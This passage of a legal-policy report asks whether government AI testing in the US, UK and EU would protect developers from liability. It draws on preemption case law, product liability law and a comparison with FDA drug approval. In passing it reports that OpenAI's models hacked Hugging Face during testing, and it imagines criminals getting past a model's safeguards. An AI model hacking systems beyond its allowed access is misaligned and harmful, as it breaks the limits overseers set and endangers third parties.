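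By five votes to four, the Court held that federal law preempted their claims. The FDA read its rules as barring generic makers from using the procedure that had been open to Wyeth, so they could not have strengthened their labels without breaking federal law. They could have asked the FDA to get the brand-name label changed, but the Court held that this did not matter, because the test was what a company could do on its own, without the government's "special permission and assistance".

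Karen Bartlett took generic sulindac for shoulder pain in 2004 and suffered a rare reaction that destroyed more than 60% of her skin or turned it into open wounds. She spent months in a coma and is now nearly blind. Her doctor admitted he had not read the label, so she could not blame the warning for his decision to prescribe the drug. She argued instead that the drug's design was unreasonably dangerous, and a jury awarded her more than $21 million.

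She lost at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Mutual Pharmaceutical Co., Inc. v. Bartlett* (2013), again by five to four. New Hampshire law required Mutual to make the drug safer or strengthen its warning. Mutual could not change the drug's chemistry, and after *Mensing* it could not change the label either. The appeals court had suggested that Mutual could have obeyed both state and federal law by not selling sulindac at all. The majority rejected this because obeying both laws would almost never be impossible if a company could always do so by leaving the market.

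In her *Mensing* dissent, reported by Courthouse News, Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that a patient's right to compensation now depended on whether the pharmacist had happened to dispense the brand-name or generic drug. The majority largely conceded that this was odd, but said that Congress had given brand-name and generic makers different duties and could change them. In 2013 the FDA proposed letting generic makers strengthen their own warnings, which would have opened them to lawsuits over inadequate warnings. It withdrew the proposal in 2018.

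The generic makers won because federal law left them no choice about the label, whereas Wyeth had a choice. Their wins did not depend on the FDA finding their warnings adequate, and in both cases the agency later called for stronger ones.

### Medical devices

Congress did write an express preemption clause for medical devices in 1976, after thousands of people had sued over the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device linked to serious infections and several deaths. The clause bars any state "requirement" about a device's safety or effectiveness that is "different from, or in addition to" a federal requirement for that device. Whether the clause blocks a claim depends on how the FDA reviewed the device.

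Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery when her pacemaker failed in 1990, and her lawyers blamed the Medtronic wire that connected it to her heart. Medtronic had brought the wire to market through the 510(k) process, which requires a company to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let her claims go ahead. The FDA had compared the wire with older ones, but it had not decided whether the wire was safe or required any particular design. It had also told Medtronic not to treat the clearance as an endorsement of the wire's safety. The Court noted that 510(k) reviews took about 20 hours on average, compared with 1,200 for full premarket approval.

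That case was *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), available on the legal website FindLaw. Charles Riegel had a heart attack in 1996, and his doctor tried to widen a blocked artery with a Medtronic balloon catheter. The label advised against using the catheter in arteries like Riegel's or inflating it beyond eight atmospheres of pressure. The doctor inflated it five times, to ten atmospheres, and it burst. Riegel survived after emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued over the catheter's design, labelling and manufacture.

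The catheter had full premarket approval, and the Riegels lost by eight votes to one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, first found that the FDA had imposed requirements on this particular catheter, because it had examined the catheter's safety and required Medtronic to get permission for any change that affected safety. He then held that the duties in New York's negligence and product liability law were state "requirements", since an award of damages pressures a company to change its behavior, much as a regulation does. The Riegels were therefore asking for state requirements on top of the federal ones.

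Scalia also argued that juries are badly placed to judge such products. The FDA weighs a device's benefits against its risks, and it once approved a heart pump for children even though fewer than half of the children who used it survived. A jury sees the injured patient but not the patients whom the device saved. This is a real weakness of jury trials, but the argument depends on how well the agency weighs benefits and risks. *Bright Line Ruling in Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, a case note on the decision, objects that if the FDA approves a dangerous device by mistake, patients now bear the consequences. The Court left open "parallel" claims, in which a patient argues that the maker broke federal requirements, for example by departing from the approved design.

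Few devices qualify for this protection. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices through the 510(k) route and gave full premarket approval to 32, or about 1%. In the longer premarket approval review, the FDA reached a decision about safety and then held the maker to it. The length of the review was not itself the legal test.

### Pesticides

The Supreme Court extended *Riegel* to pesticides on 25 June 2026. John Durnell had used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years when he developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the blood. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because Roundup's label had no cancer warning. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified Roundup's active ingredient, glyphosate, as a probable carcinogen, but the EPA has concluded many times since 1991 that it is unlikely to cause cancer. Monsanto, which makes Roundup, had settled more than 100,000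 similar claims for about $11 billion, and about 65,000 more were pending in state courts, according to The Regulatory Review.

The federal pesticide statute, FIFRA, bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" those under federal law. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), both sides accepted that Missouri's duty to warn was a labelling requirement, but they disagreed about what federal law required. Durnell argued that FIFRA and Missouri law both require adequate warnings, so the state had added nothing. Monsanto argued that the EPA-approved label was itself the federal requirement.

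Seven justices agreed with Monsanto. Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that the EPA must decide, before it registers a pesticide, that the label contains every necessary warning. The maker must then use that label until the EPA approves or orders a change, or risk civil and criminal penalties. Federal law therefore required Monsanto to sell Roundup without a cancer warning, but the jury's verdict would have required it to add one. Kavanaugh thought *Riegel*, which dealt with a nearly identical clause, settled the matter.

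Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch. She regarded the EPA's approval as a fallible judgement that a label obeys the law. Under FIFRA, registration is only initial evidence of compliance and is not a defence to an offence under the statute. She noted that the EPA had approved a Roundup label in 1999 and then penalised Monsanto because the label did not warn that the product could leak onto the user. The agency had also let other manufacturers add cancer warnings without prior approval at least six times.

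The majority answered that the provision about defences applies only when the EPA itself brings a case. It also said that Monsanto would have won even if it could have added a cancer warning on its own. The EPA had not required the warning, so a state rule requiring it would still be "in addition to" federal law. In *Wyeth*, the company lost because it was free to strengthen its label, but that freedom may not matter when there is an express clause.

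A federal appeals court had thrown out the EPA's 2020 decision on glyphosate, which weakened the agency's scientific case. That didn't matter either, because the approved label was still in force.

Lawyers disagree about how broadly the ruling applies. Herz considers it narrow because it depended on one provision of one statute and did not affect other kinds of claims. The law firm Dechert expects it to help companies in other industries because the Court listed similar clauses for over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics, food labels, and meat and poultry. The two readings are compatible. Hjelmaas suggests in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* that similar results may follow where a statute combines a comparable approval system with a similarly worded clause. No federal AI statute contains such an approval system or such a clause.

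The decision also covers only what the EPA examined. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), the Court did not treat the EPA's approval of a pesticide's label as a bar to claims by farmers who said the pesticide had stunted their crops. Kavanaugh explained that the cases differ because the EPA had not reviewed whether that pesticide worked, whereas it does review safety. The law firm Wiley Rein predicts in a client alert, *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA’s Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026), that claimants will now argue that the EPA never looked closely at the statement they are suing over.

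### State laws that reward federal approval

States can give an agency's approval more weight than Congress does, because most tort law is theirs to change. Michigan went furthest: from 1996, a drug maker was not liable there for injuries from a drug that the FDA had approved and the maker had sold as approved. The immunity did not apply if the maker had bribed an official, or if it had withheld or misrepresented required information and the FDA would have refused or withdrawn approval had it received accurate information. Michigan's governor signed a law repealing the immunity in December 2023.

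Since 2003, Texas courts have presumed that a drug maker is not liable for inadequate warnings if it gave the warnings that the FDA approved. A patient can rebut this presumption only in ways that the statute lists, such as by proving that the maker withheld important information from the FDA or kept selling the drug after the agency had ordered it off the market. Proving that a reasonable company would have given a stronger warning is not enough, so the presumption works much like immunity when a patient has no evidence of misconduct.

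A companion Texas provision covers products in general, so an AI developer might try to use it if a court decided that its model was a product. It creates a presumption in favour of a maker that complied with a mandatory federal safety standard covering the risk in question. A maker can also qualify if a federal agency approved its product for sale after fully considering its risks and benefits. A CAISI test is neither a mandatory standard nor an approval for sale. This presumption is also easier to rebut, because the claimant can argue that the federal standard was inadequate to protect the public.

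Exceptions that remove protection from makers who mislead the agency have been hard to use. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients said that bone screws in their spines had injured them, and that a consultant for the manufacturer had obtained FDA clearance for the screws by lying about their intended use. The Supreme Court held that federal law impliedly preempted the fraud claim. The FDA has its own powers to detect and punish fraud, and the justices feared that state lawsuits would interfere with those powers. They also feared that companies might protect themselves by sending the agency large amounts of unnecessary paperwork.

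Federal appeals courts then disagreed about what *Buckman* meant for the state exceptions. Two held, in cases under Michigan and Texas law, that a patient could use the exception only if the FDA itself had found fraud. Another, also applying Michigan law, let patients try to prove the fraud in court. The Supreme Court took up that case in 2008 but split four to four, leaving the disagreement unresolved. In some courts, therefore, a legislature's exception for dishonest companies has very little effect unless the FDA chooses to act.

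A state that protected developers for taking CAISI's tests would face the same problem. If Selwood, the imaginary developer, had hidden its most alarming internal results from CAISI, it would argue that only the federal government could take action over it. The argument would be weaker than in *Buckman*, because CAISI is not a regulator and has no comparable enforcement powers. Lying to a federal agency is still a crime, but prosecutors would have to bring the charge.

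### What a CAISI agreement would be worth in court

The cases that makers won in the Supreme Court tend to share three features: a federal statute backed the agency's action, the agency had made a binding decision about the specific matter in dispute, and the maker could not depart from that decision without permission. *Riegel* and *Durnell* had all three. The generic drug makers had no preemption clause and no FDA decision that a stronger warning was unnecessary, but they were legally required to copy the brand-name label.

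No statute of this kind backs CAISI's agreements. A statement in an agreement that the tests were sufficient would not help developers much, since the FDA's much more formal preamble carried no weight in *Wyeth*. Congress could change this by statute. In *Coventry Health Care v. Nevils* (2017), the Supreme Court accepted that the terms of a government contract for federal employees' health insurance displaced state law because a statute said they would.

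The agreements do not lead to a binding decision either. Before the attack on the hospitals, CAISI told Selwood about one weakness in its safeguards, but it did not decide that the rest were good enough or that the model's benefits outweighed its risks. Its position resembles the FDA's in *Lohr*, except that Medtronic needed the FDA's clearance to sell its wire, while Selwood needed no clearance. CAISI would not even have looked at the dangers behind many other injuries. If a parent sued over a chatbot's part in a child's suicide, the parent would be suing over a danger outside CAISI's tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, much as the farmers in *Bates* sued over something the EPA had not reviewed.

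Selwood could also have strengthened its safeguards, watched its users more closely or delayed the launch without asking CAISI. An impossibility defence would therefore fail for the same reason Wyeth's did. The defence would succeed if federal law set the safeguards and barred Selwood from changing them. After *Bartlett*, the hospitals could not then argue that Selwood should have kept the model off the market.

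Congress could still protect developers on much weaker grounds, perhaps by accident. Suppose it barred states from imposing safety requirements "in addition to" the federal ones on any model that CAISI had tested, while federal law required the developer only to give the testers access. A judge who followed *Lohr* might say that the government had set no safety requirements for the model, so the hospitals' claim could not add to them. A judge who read the words as literally as the *Durnell* majority did might say that any safeguard federal law had not required was an addition. On that second reading, Selwood would win even though no official had decided that its safeguards were adequate.

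## Would a government test protect a developer in British or European courts?

A government test would help a developer in British or European courts only as evidence, and often not very strong evidence. Neither Britain nor the European Union has a law that gives developers immunity or a defence for letting a government body test their models. In the most relevant English case, the judge said approval would carry most weight where a regulator had examined the whole product and found it safe enough, which AISI does not do.

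### No preemption to rely on

Medtronic and Monsanto won in the US Supreme Court because Congress had overridden state law. A developer in Britain cannot make that argument, because Britain has no division between federal regulation and state tort law. Parliament could pass an Act shielding developers of tested models from claims, as Illinois legislators tried to do, but it has not.

The EU looks more like the United States, since its law overrides conflicting national law, but for defective products it uses that power to protect claims. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, requires every member state to let people injured by defective products claim compensation. Article 3 generally bars states from offering more or less protection than the directive does, and Article 15 forbids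 national law from limiting or excluding a company's liability under it. If France copied Illinois's SB 3444, the shield would break EU law where it covered product liability. France would have more freedom to limit negligence claims, which the directive leaves to national law.

### The defences in the Consumer Protection Act

Britain's *Consumer Protection Act 1987* makes producers pay for deaths, injuries and damage to private property that a defective product causes, even if they were not careless. Section 4 gives them several defences, and a developer whose system the government has tested might try to use two of them.

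Section 4(1)(a) protects a producer if the defect is "attributable to compliance with any requirement" that legislation imposes. An AISI test is voluntary, so it is not such a requirement. Making the test compulsory would not help developers much, because handing over a model for testing does not make the model unsafe. The defence is for producers whom the law has forced to build in the danger. For example, if Parliament ordered developers to give the police a way to switch off a model's safeguards, and a criminal found it, Selwood (the imaginary developer in the hospital case) could use the defence. Selwood would be in much the same position as the generic drug makers in *Mensing*, who could not lawfully change their labels.

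Section 4(1)(e) gives a producer a defence if it can show that, given scientific and technical knowledge when it supplied the product, a producer of that kind of product could not have been expected to discover the defect. The European Commission took Britain to the EU's Court of Justice for making this defence too easy, and lost in 1997. The court held that the test is objective. A producer is judged against the most advanced knowledge of the time, as long as that knowledge was accessible, and cannot escape liability by showing that it followed its industry's usual precautions.

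A clean AISI result would give Selwood some evidence for this defence, since skilled people had looked for problems and found none. But it would show only what one team found in the time it had. The defence looks hopeless in the hospital case, because the testers had already found one way past the safeguards, and a criminal with modest skills found another five months after launch.

Selwood could not use its agreement with AISI to limit or exclude its liability as a producer to an injured person, because section 7 of the Act bars any contract term, notice or other provision from doing so.

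### What English judges have made of regulatory approval

With no defence available, Selwood would have to argue that its model was not defective. Under section 3, a product is defective if it is less safe than "persons generally are entitled to expect", given all the circumstances. Two cases about artificial hips show how approval fits into that test.

*Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a High Court judgment published by The National Archives, concerned an artificial hip whose stem broke while the patient was walking, about three years after surgeons had fitted it. DePuy had sold nearly 133,000 stems of this type and received 26 complaints of fractures. The organisation that assessed the stem under European rules had concluded that it met the safety requirements, and the experts on both sides largely agreed.

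The claim failed. Mr Justice Hickinbottom said regulatory approval was not an automatic defence but could be powerful evidence of how much safety people were entitled to expect. He thought a claimant would find it hard to argue for a higher standard if a regulator's experts had full information, had closely examined every aspect of the product's design, manufacture and marketing, and had judged it acceptably safe. He also said that meeting a mandatory standard is evidence of safety only for the matters the standard covers.

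AISI has the expertise that Hickinbottom described, but its tests lack the other features. They cover only a few hazards, AISI sees only what the developer agrees to show it, and it never declares a model acceptably safe. A good result on a cyber-attack test would still be relevant to a claim about a cyber-attack, but not to most other claims.

Two years later, the claimants in *Gee v DePuy* (2018), also published by The National Archives, argued that the court had to ignore regulatory compliance, even where the rules dealt with the danger they were complaining about. Global Compliance News reports that 312 people sued over hip implants in which metal moved against metal. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, all the components had a CE mark, the European sign that a product meets the applicable rules. Mrs Justice Andrews rejected the claimants' argument. She generally preferred the approach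 in *Wilkes*, and held that a court may consider anything that bears on how safe the product was. The claimants lost because they failed to prove that the implants were defective.

Andrews also warned judges against reintroducing ideas about negligence, because the producer's fault is irrelevant under the Act. So Selwood would gain nothing from having volunteered for a test, just as under strict liability in the United States. The test's findings would still count, and in this case they would hurt Selwood's defence.

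The findings could also go out of date. The court asks what people were entitled to expect when the product went on sale, but Andrews said the court may use everything learned since to decide whether the product met that standard. If a model did well in AISI's tests and criminals then got past its safeguards every week, the judge could rely on those failures.

Neither ruling binds other High Court judges, and both concern physical objects that a surgeon put into a patient.

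### Whether British law treats an AI model as a product

The 1987 Act may not apply to Selwood. It defines a product as "any goods or electricity", which does not obviously include a model that people use over the internet. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), which publishes opinions on how English law applies to new technology, concluded that the Act typically covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*. The legal directory Legal 500 describes the law on software the same way. The Act would probably cover a model inside a surgical robot, but probably not one on Selwood's website.

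If the attack happened in Manchester, the dead patients' families would therefore probably have to sue in negligence. They would need to persuade the judge that Selwood had a duty to protect strangers from a criminal, and English law recognises such a duty only in limited circumstances. That is a bigger obstacle than anything AISI might have said. If the families got past it, Selwood's dealings with AISI could help either side, as in an American negligence case.

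Selwood might also have passed some of the risk to someone else. The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that AI developers have far too much freedom to shift liability onto the organisations that deploy their systems.

The law on software may soon change. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 that runs until 14 January 2027. Law Commission's *Product liability* sets out its provisional proposals, including:

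- a definition of "product" that covers software and AI systems, including those supplied over the internet;
- a rebuttable presumption of defect in cases where the evidence is exceptionally difficult;
- the existing defences, with updates so that they work for digital products.

None of its key proposals would create a defence for tested models. The final report is due in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to legislate.

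Even under the proposed rules, the hospitals could not recover most of their $400 million. The 1987 Act does not cover damage to business property, and the Law Commission would extend it only to property with both private and professional uses. The government may deal with such losses separately. Its October 2026 budget promised a consultation in 2027 on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit" (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*). The government has not said whether that could mean new rights to sue, new duties for software companies, or both.

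### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU has already made the change that the Law Commission is considering. Article 4 of the directive counts software as a product, and the directive's introductory text says AI developers should be treated as manufacturers, as DataGuidance's *EU* notes. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

The directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Products already on sale by then stay under the 1985 directive, so there may be disputes over whether an updated model is a new product. Member states have until 9 December to put the new rules into national law. If a state is late, people injured there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. Northern Ireland may adopt the rules too, since it still follows some EU law. *Product Liability reform*,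 by the law firm CMS, says Northern Ireland will do so by the deadline, whereas Legal 500 says only that it may.

The defences resemble the British ones. Article 11(1)(d) protects a manufacturer if the defect is "due to compliance of the product with legal requirements", so again the law must have caused the defect. Article 11(1)(e) covers undiscoverable defects but is less generous to software companies than the British version. The manufacturer must show that the defect remained undiscoverable for as long as the manufacturer controlled the product, and a company that can still send updates has control. A test before launch gives little evidence of what Selwood could have discovered four months later. Member states may also remove this defence for particular kinds of product if they can justify doing so in the public interest.

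Under Article 7, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the relevant safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity. Under Article 10(2)(b), it must presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of harm that occurred. The manufacturer can try to rebut that presumption. A product that meets the mandatory requirements is not presumed free of defects, so the requirements set a minimum standard.

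Suppose Selwood releases its model in January 2027 and the hospitals are in Germany. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so the families could use it but the hospital group could not. The families would still have to prove that the model was defective, and a product such as a kitchen knife is not defective just because a criminal can misuse it. They would argue that Selwood foresaw this misuse and built safeguards against it, but sold the model with safeguards that were too weak.

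If a court agreed, and found that the weak safeguards had helped cause the deaths, Article 13 would prevent Selwood from reducing its liability by blaming the criminal.

The families would also have a good chance of seeing the test report. Under Article 9, once claimants show that their claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. In Europe, what a government tester tells a developer in private may therefore come out later in court.

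### The AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a legal power to demand access to a model, which AISI and CAISI lack. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if a developer's documents do not show whether it is obeying the Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. If it finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

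Developers do not need the Commission's permission to launch a model, and an evaluation that found no breach would not certify the model as safe. A finding against the developer could matter much more in court, because Article 7 of the Product Liability Directive requires judges to consider safety interventions by the authorities.

The AI Act requires developers of models that pose systemic risks to assess and reduce those risks, test their models and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out ways to meet these duties, which developers can use to show the Commission that they comply. The risks the code covers include cyber-attacks like the one on the hospitals.

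Nothing in the Act or the code exempts a developer who follows the code from claims for damages. The Act does not change existing rights to compensation, and the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Because the code is voluntary, following it would not satisfy the compliance defence.

The code could still have an indirect effect. The families might argue that Selwood broke the AI Act by doing too little about the risk of cyber-attacks, and that the court should therefore presume a defect. Selwood would reply that the Act's duties concern how a company manages risk, and so are not "product safety requirements". Courts have not yet decided this. If the families won that argument, evidence that Selwood had followed the code would make a breach harder to prove. But the families could try to prove the defect without the presumption.

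## How does AI testing compare with drug approval in powers, evidence and resources?

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has to persuade the FDA that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. AI developers don't have to prove anything similar to CAISI, and can release a model whatever the test results. CAISI's testers also have far less money and time than the FDA's drug reviewers. But they have the advantage of running the tests themselves, while the FDA mostly reviews tests run by the drugmaker.

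*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) uses the term "approval regulation" for systems like the FDA's, in which the regulator requires a company to test its product, then uses the test data to decide whether the company may sell it. A drug company needs good trial results to win approval, so the FDA can dictate how the company runs its trials. CAISI cannot order a test or veto a release.

| Step | New drug | Frontier model in the US |
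|---|---|---|
| Permission to start | FDA can block the first human trial | None needed to train a model or use it in-house |
| Early trials | Small groups; doses and side effects | Question sets, agent tests, red-teaming |
| Large trials | Hundreds or thousands of patients, usually against a comparison group | Occasional uplift studies |
| Application | Maker submits its trial and manufacturing data | None; the developer may lend CAISI the model |
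| Standard of proof | "Substantial evidence" that the drug works, plus adequate safety tests | None |
| Decision | FDA approves or refuses | Developer decides |
| Label | FDA approves the wording | Developer writes its own documentation |
| After launch | Compulsory side-effect reports; FDA can require more trials or withdraw approval | Testers may re-test; no general federal duty to report harm |

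### Permission and trials

A drug company tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals first. Before giving it to people, the company applies to the FDA for permission to study an "investigational new drug", then waits 30 days. The FDA can put the trial on hold if it thinks the volunteers would face an unreasonable risk. If the FDA does nothing, the trial can go ahead, provided an ethics committee approves it.

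A company doesn't need a federal agency's approval to train a frontier model or use it internally. Carpenter and Ezell point out that this gap is more serious for AI than for drugs. A drug that never reaches the market hurts few people, but a thief can copy an unreleased model and use it. Models can also do damage during development, as OpenAI's did when they hacked Hugging Face during testing in 2026. A check in the weeks before release comes too late to prevent that kind of harm.

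Human trials have three phases. In Phase 1 the company typically gives the drug to 20 to 80 people, most of them healthy, to look for toxic effects and tolerable doses. In Phase 2 it gives the drug to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In Phase 3 it enrols several hundred to several thousand patients and usually assigns them at random to the drug or to a placebo or existing treatment.

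The numbers grow because small trials miss rare side effects. If a side effect strikes a fraction p of patients, the chance of seeing at least one case among n patients is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A side effect that strikes one patient in 1,000 has about an 8% chance of appearing at least once in a trial of 80 people and a 95% chance in a trial of 3,000. This reasoning works for drugs because nobody is looking for the patients whom the drug will harm. A criminal attacking a model's safeguards keeps trying until something works, so a failure rate measured on ordinary prompts gives no comparable estimate of the risk.

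AISI has tiers of testing that look a little like the three phases. In the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an early post, it described them as a pilot and an ideal to work towards:

- Light testing consists of automated tests across many areas. The tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting.
- Standard testing adds hand-made elicitation, new attack strategies and some expert red-teaming. It takes one to two weeks.
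- Elevated testing brings in full expert red-teaming and sometimes uplift studies, and can last several weeks.

AISI's tiers differ from drug trial phases, though, in what leads to further testing. A drug that does well in Phase 1 goes on to harder and larger trials, and it normally has to get through all of them to reach patients. Under AISI's scheme, a model gets heavier testing if the light tests turn up something worrying or surprising, so a model that looks harmless in the first tier may get no further tests. The models with the cleanest results may therefore be the ones testers have examined least, which weakens the case for courts treating a clean result as proof of safety.

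### What counts as enough evidence

After the trials, the company sends the FDA an application, which Carpenter and Ezell call "massive". It contains the trial results, the animal studies and details of how the company will make the drug. FDA reviewers often do their own analysis of the data, and inspectors may visit the factory and the clinics that ran the trials.

Congress set the standard of proof for drugs in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States. The maker must supply "substantial evidence" that the drug does what the label claims, meaning "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. For decades the FDA generally read this as requiring at least two convincing trials. Since 1997 the statute has expressly allowed it to rely on one trial with confirming evidence. The FDA must also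 refuse an application if the company has not carried out adequate safety tests by all methods reasonably applicable, even if nobody has shown that the drug is dangerous.

Missing evidence counts against the maker in drug approval but has no formal consequence in AI testing. If CAISI runs out of time before it reaches a conclusion about a model's chemical abilities, the developer does not have to wait or do the missing tests itself.

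The FDA also knows in advance what a successful trial would look like, because a company normally names the main outcome and the statistical test before it enrols patients. AISI said it wanted to do something similar in the longer term, by defining the abilities that would signal severe risk and deciding before testing which results would meet that threshold. Until testers have such thresholds, they can tell a developer what its model did, but not whether it passed.

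Unlike the FDA, the testers do not weigh benefits against risks. This is a particular problem in cybersecurity, where the same ability can help both attackers and defenders. A model that finds flaws in hospital software could help the hospital repair them or help a criminal break in. A high score on a cyber test shows that a model has the ability, but somebody still has to judge whether releasing the model would do more good than harm. A public body makes that judgement for FDA-approved drugs, while AI developers make it for their own models.

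### Decision, label and monitoring

If the FDA is not satisfied, it sends the company a letter listing the deficiencies, and the company cannot sell the drug until it has dealt with them. Selwood, the imaginary developer in the hospital case, did not have to show anyone before launch that its repair would work against slightly different prompts. Under a system like the FDA's, the regulator's letter would have listed the weakness CAISI found, and Selwood would have needed the regulator to accept its repair.

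The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, which the label lists along with the doses and warnings. Doctors may prescribe it for other uses, but the company generally may not advertise it for those uses. General-purpose models have no equivalent list. A developer publishes its own account of what a model can do and what it tested, and neither CAISI nor AISI approves the wording.

Once a drug is on sale, its maker must report serious and unexpected side effects to the FDA within 15 days of learning of them. The FDA can require more trials, order a new warning or withdraw its approval. This oversight is weaker in practice. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later the makers had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies.

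AISI also tests models after release, and has listed changes that should prompt reassessment, such as new tools, additional training and longer inputs. But developers can make those changes without asking permission, so a court could not assume that the model in use is the same in the relevant respects as the one AISI tested. A drug maker needs the FDA's approval before making any substantial change to a drug's formula, which keeps the tablet on sale the same in those respects as the one the FDA reviewed.

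### What the testers say their results mean

In the same early post, the AI Security Institute wrote that in its view "the science is too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as certification, by which it meant confident assurance that a system is safe. It saw testing as a way to check developers' claims, help them improve their safeguards and keep the government informed. It added that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a determined attacker could.

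That post is about two years old, and evaluation methods have improved since. But AISI still does not certify models, and CAISI's guidance on uplift studies is still a draft. A developer could not show that the science had matured just by pointing to a longer list of tests.

The American institute was just as cautious. When it and AISI published their joint results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024, they warned that their time and resources had been limited, and that more of either might have broadened their findings. CAISI does not promise approval in its newer agreements either. The FDA must reach a conclusion about each drug's safety before it lets the company sell it, and it stands by that conclusion until it revises it. A statute that treated a CAISI report as a finding of safety would attribute to CAISI a conclusion it had declined to reach.

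### Executive Order 14409

The newest federal testing process comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the process in three steps.

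Officials first had to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, uses the benchmark to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see them.

The government then had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The period ends when those partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and says it is unclear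 what would happen if the testers had not finished in time.

Finally, the order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The president probably had little choice. Just Security argues that an administration could not lawfully create such a requirement without an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and the order relies on no such statute.

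Section 5(c) is the clause most relevant to a lawsuit, though commentators have mostly ignored it. Under it, the order creates no right or benefit that anyone can enforce in court against the government "or any other person". Presidents put this clause in most executive orders, but it still helps an injured person here, because a developer could not treat the order itself as a source of legal protection. The clause also means that the hospitals could not sue Selwood merely for staying out of the framework.

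The order also makes it harder to say which test a liability shield would refer to. It covers cyber capabilities but not chemical or biological ones. It puts the NSA director in charge of designating models and gives the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, only a consulting role. A developer could therefore have an agreement with CAISI but no involvement in the NSA process, or the reverse. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that other gaps could arise if big developers stay out, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the danger.

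The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres as assessors. The FDA also holds both roles, so combining them cannot be the whole problem. But the FDA is subject to checks that a classified benchmark mostly lacks: it publishes its standards and much of its reasoning about approved drugs, often asks outside experts for advice in public meetings, and has to defend its decisions if a company sues.

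### The unpublished framework

White House officials went over the finished framework with companies on 4 August 2026 and told them it would stay private. Outsiders know about it mainly through journalists' unnamed sources. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the 30 days, the government is to keep the models in high-security environments, limit which employees can use them and log who does. Several officials, rather than a single office, take part in the review. Officials reportedly urged companies to send versions close to those they planned to release, which would reduce the problem of testing one model and selling another.

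Even the extent of the companies' commitment is unclear. Fortune (2026) reported that those at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that no participant had publicly described a final agreement. Both could be true if the companies agreed informally. CBS News reported that the White House had still not published the framework on 10 September. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, listed basic questions that were still open, including which models the framework covers.

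There is a good reason to keep the tests secret, since publishing a set of hacking tests could help attackers. But secrecy is also a serious obstacle to using the results in court. A judge asked to give weight to Selwood's participation would need to know what the NSA had tested and what result it considered acceptable, and Selwood itself might not know these things.

### The suspension of Fable 5

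President Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing power. Ten days later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it would need an export licence before giving any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

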